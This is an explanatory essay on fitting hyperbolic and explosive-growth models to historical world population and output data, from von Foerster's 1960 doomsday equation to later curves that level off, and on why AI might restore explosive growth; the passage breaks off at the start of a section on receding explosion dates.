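# Fitting explosive-growth and takeoff models to historical economic data

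## Growth rates, growth models and ten thousand years of data

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economic historians have made rough estimates of it going back to before farming began, and a small group of researchers has fitted equations to those estimates to project how growth might change. This work is relevant to AI because some of the equations imply that machines able to do human work could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today.

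Two historical records suggest different forecasts of economic growth. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable 2% or so a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Over ten thousand years, however, the growth rate of gross world product (GWP) has itself risen. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), puts it at about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. Extending the US trend gives growth of about 2% in 2100, while extending the GWP pattern gives another tenfold rise within decades, to 30% a year, the level above which Davidson calls growth explosive.

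Davidson took these dates from a series his colleague David Roodman compiled. The growth rates below follow from the population and income estimates in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Period | Population, % a year | Income per person, % a year | GWP, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
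| 1–1000 CE | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1400–1500 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

In this data, growth averaged 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913 and did not pass 3% until the 1950s, later than Davidson dates it. Growth also did not rise steadily, since the world economy grew more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it. The ancient figures are reconstructions with wide margins of error, but the broad acceleration is far larger than those margins.

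The two records conflict partly because they measure different things. American income per person leaves out population growth and the catch-up of poor countries with rich ones, while GWP includes both. For most of history, GWP grew almost entirely because population did. On Roodman's figures, population rose 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person rose only from $400 to $712 a year. The rest of the conflict is over which record to extrapolate. Davidson would rely more on the American record for the near future, since its data are newer and better, and would give the longer record more weight the further ahead the forecast reaches. Improving on that approach requires some explanation of why growth sped up and why it then held steady.

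### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. At 2% a year it doubles every 35 years, however large it has become. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time, and hyperbolic when the rate rises as a power of the level:

g = s·y^B

In this equation, y is GWP, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is the same at any size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, and if B is 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to world population.

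A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the explosion date. Suppose the economy is growing at 2% and B is 1. The first doubling takes 25 years. By then growth has risen to 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, and the one after that takes 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 50 years.

The general formula needs only a little calculus. Since the growth rate is the change in y divided by y, the equation above amounts to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Now track y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, and after substitution everything cancels except −s·B, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line. It starts at y₀^(−B), where y₀ is the present level, and hits zero after y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years, at which point y is infinite. Because present growth is g = s·y₀^B, that wait is simply

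time left = 1/(B·g)

An economy growing at 2% a year is 50 years from the explosion if B = 1 and 100 years if B = 0.5. *Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the same arithmetic to show that with a B of roughly 0.5, an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from the explosion.

The g in the formula is the growth rate on the fitted curve, which may differ from actual current growth. If actual growth has dropped below the curve, the curve's explosion date will be sooner than the one obtained by putting today's growth into the formula. Acceleration alone also does not imply an explosion date. Roodman points out that a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee produces double exponentials, curves that can rise ever faster without reaching infinity at any date. The finite date comes from the assumption that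 growth depends on a power of size.

### Why size should matter

That assumption needs a reason behind it, and economists look for one in the production function, an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common version, called Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor, and A is the level of technology. In this form, A is the same as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor do not explain. The exponents on capital and labor add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output. The usual defence of this is replication, the argument that adding an identical factory on identical land with identical workers would double output.

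*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of growth on the observation that designs are nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can use the same design at once, whereas a machine or an hour of work is rival because using it in one place prevents its use in another. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes the drive with one factory and 100 workers. With two factories and 200 workers, it would make twice as much storage from the same design. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled its output.

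Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The multiple depends on how much better the technology gets, but any improvement takes it above two. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling A along with K and L multiplies output by four. Romer's firm gets only three because twice the design effort improved the drive by half. Jones points out that raising the productivity of a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person.

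In Romer's model, the growth rate depends on human capital, the stock of trained skill, so a larger population does not guarantee faster economic growth. A populous country with too little human capital may not grow at all.

### How ideas accumulate

How quickly the stock of ideas grows depends on how many people look for new ones and on how hard the search is. Growth theorists put both into one equation:

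dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

R is research effort and c is a constant. Lambda (λ) measures how much discovery speeds up when research effort increases. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. Phi (φ) measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of discovery. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus did for physics, and negative if the easy discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder.

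Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c·R^λ·A^(φ−1). For that rate to hold steady, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the drag from A^(φ−1), which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, with beta defined as (1 − φ)/λ:

growth rate of ideas = growth rate of research effort / β

Beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (Jones uses beta for 1 − φ alone, which is the same when lambda is 1.) With a beta of 3.1 and research effort growing 4% a year, ideas grow about 1.3% a year. If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls toward zero, although researchers keep making discoveries.

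These numbers are close to the American ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. It had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth had if anything declined. Research productivity, meaning TFP growth per unit of effort, had fallen by a factor of 41. Assuming that lambda is 1, they calculated a beta of 3.4; Roodman cites 3.1 from the version published in 2020. Beta varies widely between fields. For the density of computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found a beta of only 0.2. The industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep density growing at the same rate, but that rate was 35% a year.

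In semi-endogenous growth theories, beta is above zero, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and growth in income per person settles at a rate proportional to population growth.

Roodman finds this hard to square with the American record, in which population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth held up. Jones replies that ideas cross borders, so each country's growth depends on researchers worldwide. He also argues that the United States has not been on its long-run path. By his accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue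 indefinitely. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the steady 2% trend of the last 150 years owes a good deal to temporary boosts that happened to follow one another.

### The loop from ideas to people and back

In the models discussed so far, research effort grows for reasons outside the model. The accelerating models explain that growth within the model. Davidson calls an input accumulable when more output leads to more of that input. Capital is the standard example, because part of each year's output goes into new machines.

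Suppose capital, K, is an economy's only input, output is K^α, and people invest a fixed share i of output, with no depreciation. The growth rate of capital is then i·K^(α−1). With α at 0.3, a typical estimate for capital, the exponent is negative, so growth slows as capital accumulates because each new unit adds less output than the last. With α at exactly 1, growth is exponential. With α above 1, the expression has the form of the hyperbolic equation, with a scale exponent of α − 1. More generally, growth in a Cobb-Douglas economy tends to accelerate when the exponents on all the accumulable inputs add up to more than 1, unless ideas get harder to find very quickly. Capital's exponent alone is well below 1, but the exponents on capital, labor and ideas together add up to well over 1.

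For most of history, labor could accumulate too. More food meant that more children survived, and more people meant more potential inventors. Davidson describes this as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 how this loop leads to the hyperbolic equation. Assume, as he did, that population always grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Land is fixed, and a is its exponent in production, so output is A·L^(1−a) and income per person is A·L^(−a). For income to stay put, technology must rise in step with L^a. If research effort is proportional to population and lambda is 1, ideas grow at a rate proportional to L·A^(−β), and putting L^a in place of A turns this into L^(1−aβ). Population growth is just idea growth divided by a, so it follows the same power, and with income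 per person fixed, so does GWP. The scale exponent is

B = 1 − a·β

Under this formula, growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. If a is 0.1, the weight Roodman gives to natural resources in an illustrative simulation, a beta of 3.1 still leaves B at 0.69. But the acceleration can easily vanish with a larger a. If land counts for a third of production, the same beta brings B almost exactly to zero, and the loop yields plain exponential growth.

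We have little reason to think that a beta measured on twentieth-century America also held in the Bronze Age. Roodman put the ancient and modern evidence on a common scale, where zero means that existing technology neither raises nor lowers what a given amount of research spending achieves. The data of Bloom and colleagues give −3.0, while the GWP series since 10,000 BCE gives about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. The gap between the two estimates is wide, though the second depends on a chain of simplifying assumptions.

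The feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century. As countries grew richer, their birth rates fell, a change known as the demographic transition, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop and produce explosive growth, because more output can buy more computers to do the work, including research.

### Fitting and calibrating

All of these models have parameters, such as B, beta and the exponents in the production function, whose values theory does not determine. A researcher can obtain these values in two ways.

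Fitting a model means choosing the values that bring it closest to a set of data, by some stated rule. Roodman uses maximum likelihood, which selects the values under which the observed GWP series would have been most probable. For the figures since 10,000 BCE, this gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error measures how precisely the data determine B if the equation has the right form, but it doesn't test whether the form is right.

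Calibrating a model means taking its parameter values from evidence outside the series being studied and then seeing how the model behaves. The same paper by Roodman does this with a simulated economy whose inputs are technology, capital, population and human capital, all of which can be accumulated. He set the share of output that goes into technology at 2.5%, roughly what the world spends on research and development, and took the exponent on capital from a well-known 1992 study. For the effect of technology on family size, the literature gave him a direction but no magnitude, and he says he picked one arbitrarily. Population starts at 1 and the other inputs start at a lower common level. If that level is 0.03117, the economy barely moves for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, but if it is 0.03107, the economy decays. Roodman chose the higher level to put the explosion near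 1800, so the date is not evidence for the model. The exercise does illustrate how unstable an economy becomes when output can be invested in every input.

In practice, researchers mix the two methods and the terms for them. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language essay on the same research, describes the statistical model as "calibrated to match GWP history", though by the definitions above he fitted it. Modelers also use estimates from fitting in calibration. Bloom and colleagues, for example, estimated beta from American data that begin in the 1930s, assuming that lambda is 1. A modeler who uses their estimate to simulate another economy is calibrating, and relies on both that assumption and data from a limited period.

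## Curves fitted to population and output against time

The most direct way to fit a growth equation is to solve it for the level at each date and fit the resulting curve to the historical estimates. Since 1960, researchers have done this for world population, and more recently for world output. The curves follow the data closely on a graph, and their explosion dates usually fall within a lifetime of the last observation.

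### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the way biologists model animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so births minus deaths per head falls as the flies multiply, and their numbers level off. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at reducing hazards and improving living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

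growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent B of 1/k. As with any hyperbolic growth, N^(−B) falls in a straight line and hits zero at the explosion date, t₀. Raising that line to the power −k gives the population in year t, with K standing for a collection of constants:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

For data, they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, discarding any that seemed to repeat another source. They then used least squares, which picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

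N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population in any year was roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left. The fraction .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, as the physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out.

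The formula gives 2.7 billion people for 1958 and about 95 million for the year 1. The economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates most later researchers used, put the population in the year 1 at 231 million, so the close fit reported in 1960 must have relied on much lower ancient figures. The formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and colleagues remarked that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

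### Fixing the explosion date

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log N = log K − k·log(t₀ − t)

Once t₀ has a value, plotting the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the years left until the explosion turns this equation into a straight line with slope −k, which can be fitted by hand. Roodman suspects that the 1960 calculation was done this way, with the date chosen somewhat informally first, because it is unclear how anyone would have estimated all three values together with a slide rule. If he is right, the margin of error on the exponent is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the date.

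The horizontal axis depends on the assumed date of the explosion, so a straight line on these axes is weak evidence that the date is correct. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had trouble identifying the date from data up to 1998. When they tried to estimate all the parameters at once, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. They then fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn. All three fits captured the acceleration, though a later date improved the fit to recent centuries and worsened it for early ones. The exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, because a later explosion needs a steeper curve to pass through the same points.

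They also fitted a formula with an added constant, letting the date vary freely, and got 2078 with an exponent of 1.9. Adding a wave around the trend gave an earlier date, 2056. Small changes to the data moved the date by up to about ten years, but removing the last three points, so that the series ended in 1970, changed the results markedly.

### Output and the squared hyperbola

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) fitted two curves to Maddison's 2001 estimates of world GDP from the year 1 to 1973. In a simple hyperbola, output varies inversely with the years left until the explosion date, when the curve reaches infinity. In a quadratic hyperbola, output varies inversely with the square of those years. The quadratic hyperbola fitted GDP better, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in the data that a curve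 accounts for) of 0.9986 against 0.9956. Its explosion date was 23 July 2005. The simple hyperbola fitted population better, with an R-squared of 0.9991 against 0.9963.

An exponent of 2 on the years left means a scale exponent of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman later obtained by a different method. Korotayev gives a theoretical reason to expect the exponent of 2 in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*. Suppose population follows a simple hyperbola. More people make more inventions, so the surplus each person produces above subsistence rises in proportion to population. Total surplus is population times surplus per person, so it follows the square of the hyperbola.

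This argument applies only to the surplus. Korotayev and Malkov estimate that subsistence took $440 of the average output of $444 per person in the year 1. Their theory therefore implies that ancient GDP should have been almost exactly proportional to population, and that the square of population should have described GDP well only once the surplus was large.

### Reciprocals and the missing takeoff

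If the exponent is exactly 1, the explosion date, t₀, need not be chosen in advance. The reciprocal of the level, 1/N, equals (t₀ − t)/K, so its plot against t is a straight line that reaches zero at t₀. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, plotted Maddison's GDP estimates this way. He found a straight line from 1000 to 1955 that would reach zero in 1972, but the data bend away from it after 1955.

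Nielsen concludes that the world economy never took off. He disputes the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which describes a long stagnation followed by a sudden escape. According to Nielsen, there was no stagnation, and the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth. He is right that appearances can mislead, because on linear axes a hyperbola looks flat for centuries and then nearly vertical, although the same equation describes it throughout.

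Nielsen's fit does not show that the Industrial Revolution had no effect. Maddison has no estimates between the years 1 and 1000 or between 1000 and 1500, and his figure for the year 1 is 77% above Nielsen's curve. Plotting reciprocals also makes modern departures from the curve look small. If output in 1913 had been 30% above the curve, its point would have moved by less than 2% of the line's height at the year 1000, which is hard to see without enlarging the plot. Even a perfect fit would not establish the claim, because the growth rate on a hyperbola has to keep rising, and steam power and factories may be what made it rise.

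The hyperbolas Nielsen fitted to regional data go to infinity in 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. Hyperbolas that go to infinity in different years do not add up to a hyperbola, so the regional and world curves cannot all be exact laws.

Yakovenko also plots reciprocals, of population, and finds a break close to the Industrial Revolution. He divides history into stages:

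- From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, taking 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7.
- From 3000 BCE to about 1700, growth accelerated slowly, on a curve that would have exploded in the year 3130.
- From about 1700 to 2000, population followed a much faster curve, soon close to a simple hyperbola, with an explosion date of 2030.
- Since 2000, population has fallen below that curve.

His formulas imply that population growth jumped from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year at the crossing point in 1693, a change he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. By contrast, Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, draws one straight line from 1400 to 1950, with nothing unusual around 1700.

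They used different compilations of ancient estimates, which may explain some of the disagreement. Yakovenko's method also makes the change look more abrupt than it may have been, because he fits two separate curves and dates the switch to the year they cross. Gradual acceleration over a century or two would also produce a crossing. His date of 2030 depends on the formula he chose for the recent slowdown. He acknowledges that 2040 and 2050 give decent fits up to 2000, but says that with those dates his formula cannot follow the later data.

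### Why a high R-squared is weak evidence

R-squared compares a curve's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average of the data. A flat line is a very poor fit for anything that has grown as much as world output, so almost any curve that rises steeply at the end will have a high R-squared.

Korotayev and Malkov's two GDP curves illustrate how little this settles. The table gives the output implied by each of their formulas and, in the last column, by Nielsen's straight line. Output is in billions of 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries.

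| Year | Quadratic hyperbola (explodes 2006) | Simple hyperbola (explodes 1987) | Nielsen's hyperbola (explodes 1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 115 | 59 |
| 1000 | 18 | 231 | 120 |
| 1500 | 69 | 468 | 248 |
| 1820 | 513 | 1,365 | 770 |
| 1913 | 2,052 | 3,080 | 1,980 |
| 1950 | 5,660 | 6,160 | 5,290 |
| 1973 | 16,299 | 16,279 | past its explosion date |

The quadratic and simple hyperbolas are almost identical in 1973 and within 9% of each other in 1950, but they differ by a factor of 26 in the year 1. Maddison's estimate of output for that year is $102.5 billion. The simple hyperbola overshoots this by 12%, and the quadratic hyperbola, despite its higher R-squared, gives a value that is 4% of the estimate.

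When a curve is fitted to output in dollars, an error of $98 billion in the year 1 barely affects R-squared, because it counts the same as an error of 0.6% in 1973. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few decades of data, even if the series covers two thousand years. The same is true of population. Korotayev and Malkov's best curve has an R-squared of 0.9991 but puts 81 million people in the year 1, about a third of Maddison's figure. Fitting logarithms instead would give equal weight to equal percentage errors, and fitting reciprocals would give the most weight to the distant past.

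Errors in neighboring years also tend to be similar. A plague that kills a tenth of the population lowers the figures for many years afterward, and a curve that is too high in 1960 will almost certainly be too high in 1961. Annual data for recent decades therefore add many points but little independent evidence. Johansen and Sornette also note that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, which may have smoothed them. Korotayev and Malkov report that the odds of their correlations arising by chance are far below one in ten thousand, but such calculations normally treat the observations as independent.

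The explosion date is also a fitted parameter. To match the data, a curve has to stay finite up to the last observation and rise steeply just before it, which tends to place the explosion soon afterward. Korotayev and Malkov's four fits to data ending in 1973 explode in 1987, 2006, 2014 and 2065. Most of the information about the date comes from the end of the series. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date only to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

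These problems also make the margins of error unreliable. The 5.5-year margin quoted in 1960 would be meaningful only if the formula were correct and the method allowed for correlated errors. According to Roodman, most of the later studies that fitted levels evidently produced no standard errors. He and Kremer instead modeled growth from each observation to the next, which avoids treating every level as independent evidence.

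### Shape, mechanism and persistence

Even allowing for these objections, growth sped up over the long run. An exponential curve through 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE and 8.1 billion in 2023, the endpoints of Yakovenko's data, would put about 2.3 billion people in the year 1. That is ten times Maddison's estimate, and no plausible error in the ancient figures is that large.

Von Foerster and colleagues derived their equation from cooperation against natural hazards, and Kremer derived the same equation from inventors and a limited food supply. Because both explanations lead to the same curve, a good fit is not evidence for one over the other.

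Both also treat humanity as a single connected population, which it was not. Korotayev and Malkov answer the objection that people in Tasmania or Hawaii had no contact with Eurasia by arguing that most people lived in a belt of societies across Eurasia and North Africa, through which crops, livestock, wheels and metalworking spread. Archaeology supports this to some extent. But they also treat the hyperbolic trend itself as evidence that these societies formed one system, which assumes the mechanism that the trend is supposed to support.

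A good fit does not show that a trend will last. Nielsen fits a separate hyperbola to population between 10,000 and 500 BCE, and his parameters imply that population would have reached infinity around 100 BCE. Instead, it moved onto a much slower growth path over the thousand years after 500 BCE.

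## Forecasts with dates attached and how they fared

The best-known explosion date comes from a formula that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, under which world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to the United Nations figure DeGeurin cites in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Gibbs reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that many countries now worry about low birth rates.

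### How seriously von Foerster meant it

Von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the middle of the formula's margin of error and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news report quoted at length in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the match with von Foerster's birthday was a joke.

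Accounts differ on how seriously von Foerster meant the rest of the paper. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that he did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and calls it a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with unchanging rules is hopeless for a system that can adapt. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, is less sure. His *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes how von Foerster, a trained magician, defended the article in print without ever suggesting it was a joke, then never wrote about population again. Von Foerster once mistook a reader's joking letter for an attack and sent *Science*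 a withering reply, which he had to rewrite when he learned of his mistake.

The paper can be read as both a warning and a serious forecast. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population constant. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. But the paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and it expresses considerable confidence that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations.

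The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026). Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but von Foerster's paper did discuss smaller families as something governments might have to bring about, for example through taxes.

### The replies in Science

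Demographers objected at once. In 1961 Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* that most of them had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Von Foerster and his coauthors replied by repeating their contrast between people and fruit flies and suggesting that Coale find a physicist to help him with the equations.

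Others correctly pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes, but this limit is loose. On the 1960 curve the doubling time is about half the time left, so it does not drop below nine months until the middle of 2025. A somewhat tighter limit assumes that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each has a baby every year and that nobody dies. Population would then grow by 25% a year, a rate the formula passes in late 2022. The curve therefore had to fail before its explosion date, but these limits did not prevent it from holding for about sixty years.

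The public health expert Harold Dorn expected the forecast to fail much sooner, predicting in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

### Levels and growth rates

The formula also implies a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) in year t, or 2.7% in 1990. The table compares the formula's populations and growth rates with the actual ones. Actual populations up to 2010 are averages of several published series, including the UN's, taken from *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014). The growth rates are averages over the ten years after each date, except the last actual rate, which covers 2010 to 2026.

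| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth after that year, formula (% a year) | Growth after that year, actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 | about 1 |
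| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8 | – | – |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | – | – |

For more than thirty years, the formula's forecasts would have looked too low to anyone who checked only the population. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two such checks from *Science*. James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* appeared in July 1975. The formula gave 3.6 billion for that year, and the actual figure was about 4.0 billion. When Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in September 1987, the population was about 0.35 billion above the formula's figure.

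Population's lead over the formula disappeared around 1993, according to MacEachern. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the explosion date, but that the data since 1960 as a whole no longer supported the model. For 1999 the formula gave 6.6 billion, while the actual population was about 6 billion, and the gap then widened very quickly.

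The actual growth rate fell below the formula's around 1975, nearly twenty years before the population itself fell below the formula's figure. Golosovsky's *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (2010) puts the peak in population growth at about 2.1% in 1962, when the formula gave 1.5%. The actual rate then gradually fell while the formula's rose. In 1987, the population was still above the formula's figure but was growing at about 1.7% a year, compared with the formula's 2.5%.

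The delay arose because fast growth after the Second World War had put population about 12% above the curve by 1970. If growth is half a percentage point a year below the curve's rate, the curve takes more than twenty years to catch up. Population reflects all past growth, so it responds slowly when the process behind it changes.

Growth rates also have a drawback, since they fluctuate more. Taagepera attributes the very high rates around 1960 to recovery from wartime losses, and an observer in 1965 could reasonably have taken the first decline for the end of that recovery. By the late 1980s this explanation was no longer plausible. Dorn was therefore wrong about how soon the forecast would look unreliable, though checking growth rates could have exposed the problem within about 25 years.

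The economist Javier Birchenall, in a comment that *Science* published in October 2026, blames the failure on "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Growth in the mid-twentieth century was exceptional, but the formula's growth rate for the 1950s was below the actual one, so the forecast did not simply project the postwar boom forward. It assumed that an acceleration many centuries old would continue, and the acceleration stopped within a few years of the forecast's publication.

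### Curves that level off

Later modelers kept the hyperbola for the past and changed its ending. In 1996 the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza began with the yearly increase in population, which on a simple hyperbola is C/(t₀ − t)², where C is a constant and t₀ the explosion date. As Golosovsky describes it, Kapitza added a second term to the denominator:

yearly increase = C / ((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is about 45 years, which Kapitza took as the lifespan of a generation. Centuries before t₀, the extra term hardly matters. At t₀ it keeps the yearly increase finite, and afterward the increase shrinks at the same rate it rose. Adding up all the yearly increases gives a final population of πC/τ, which is 12.6 billion using the 1960 fit's value of 180 billion for C.

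By 1996 the growth rate had been falling for over thirty years, so the slowdown was no longer a prediction, but the shape of the curve can still be tested. Whatever the values of C and t₀, if τ is 45 years the growth rate peaks at 1.6% a year, about 19 years before t₀, when population is 37% of its final level. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1%, when there were about 3.15 billion people. If that was 37% of the final level, population should level off at about 8.5 billion, but it has nearly reached that number and is still growing. A later t₀ gives a more plausible ceiling but puts the peak in the growth rate too late.

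The political scientist Rein Taagepera proposed a more flexible curve:

P = A / [ln(B + e^((D − t)/τ))]^M

P is population, t is time, and the other letters are constants. (B here is unrelated to the scale exponent.) Long before the date D, the exponential term is so large that the logarithm is close to (D − t)/τ, and the curve is practically a hyperbola that goes to infinity at D. Long after D, the exponential term approaches zero, leaving ln B in the denominator, and population levels off. Taagepera set D at 1980 and τ at 22.9 years, close to the time a newborn takes to reach adulthood, and obtained a population ceiling of 10.2 billion.

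Taagepera's curve stays within 10% of the average historical estimates from the year 400 to 2010, apart from a surge around 1200 to 1300 and the Black Death. It gives 7.6 billion people for 2020 and 8.3 billion for 2030. Population reached 8.3 billion in 2026, when the curve gives 8.1 billion, so the forecast is 2% or 3% low. Standard demographic projections from the same period, which he averaged for comparison, are low by a similar amount.

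This is a good result but an easy one to get, because most of the people who will be alive in fifteen years have already been born. Taagepera also had half a century of slowing growth to work from, and his curve has five adjustable constants. The same curve fits poorly before the year 400, giving 47 million people for 10,000 BCE, thirteen times the usual estimate. He suspects that some basic factor changed around the year 200, and warns that another such change would make his projections worthless.

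### The singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette, whose fits to population gave such different dates, did not expect an infinite population either. They interpreted the explosion date as the point where the system changes state and the equation stops applying, which is often what an infinity in an equation means in physics.

Their full method adds a wave to the hyperbola. Each cycle of the wave is shorter than the one before by a constant ratio, so the cycles crowd together as the explosion date approaches. The spacing of past booms and slumps therefore gives some information about the date that the trend alone does not. The wave also adds several constants that must be estimated from a short record. They estimated a date of 2052, with a margin of ten years, from population and economic output together. They put the peak in population growth at about 1970 and read it as a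 sign that the transition had already begun, some eighty years before the estimated date.

Golosovsky accepts the idea of a change of regime but thinks it has already happened. He notes that growth in population and in surplus output per person both began to slow in the 1960s, when there were about 3 billion people, and that population growth slowed sharply. He argues that a gradual shift in the balance between several forces should have produced a smoother slowdown, and he compares the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing. He suggests that the new kind of order is globalization, which he measures partly by the share of Europeans living in what became the European Union, though he admits that this indicator is very crude. The simultaneous slowdowns are also weak evidence, since the end of the postwar boom could have caused both without any phase transition.

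### Why the explosion date recedes

If a hyperbolic law governs growth, new data should barely change the explosion date it predicts. For a time, the date held steady. *Doomsday* used estimates up to 1958 and arrived at 2026, and *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* arrived at the same year starting from the population in 1972.

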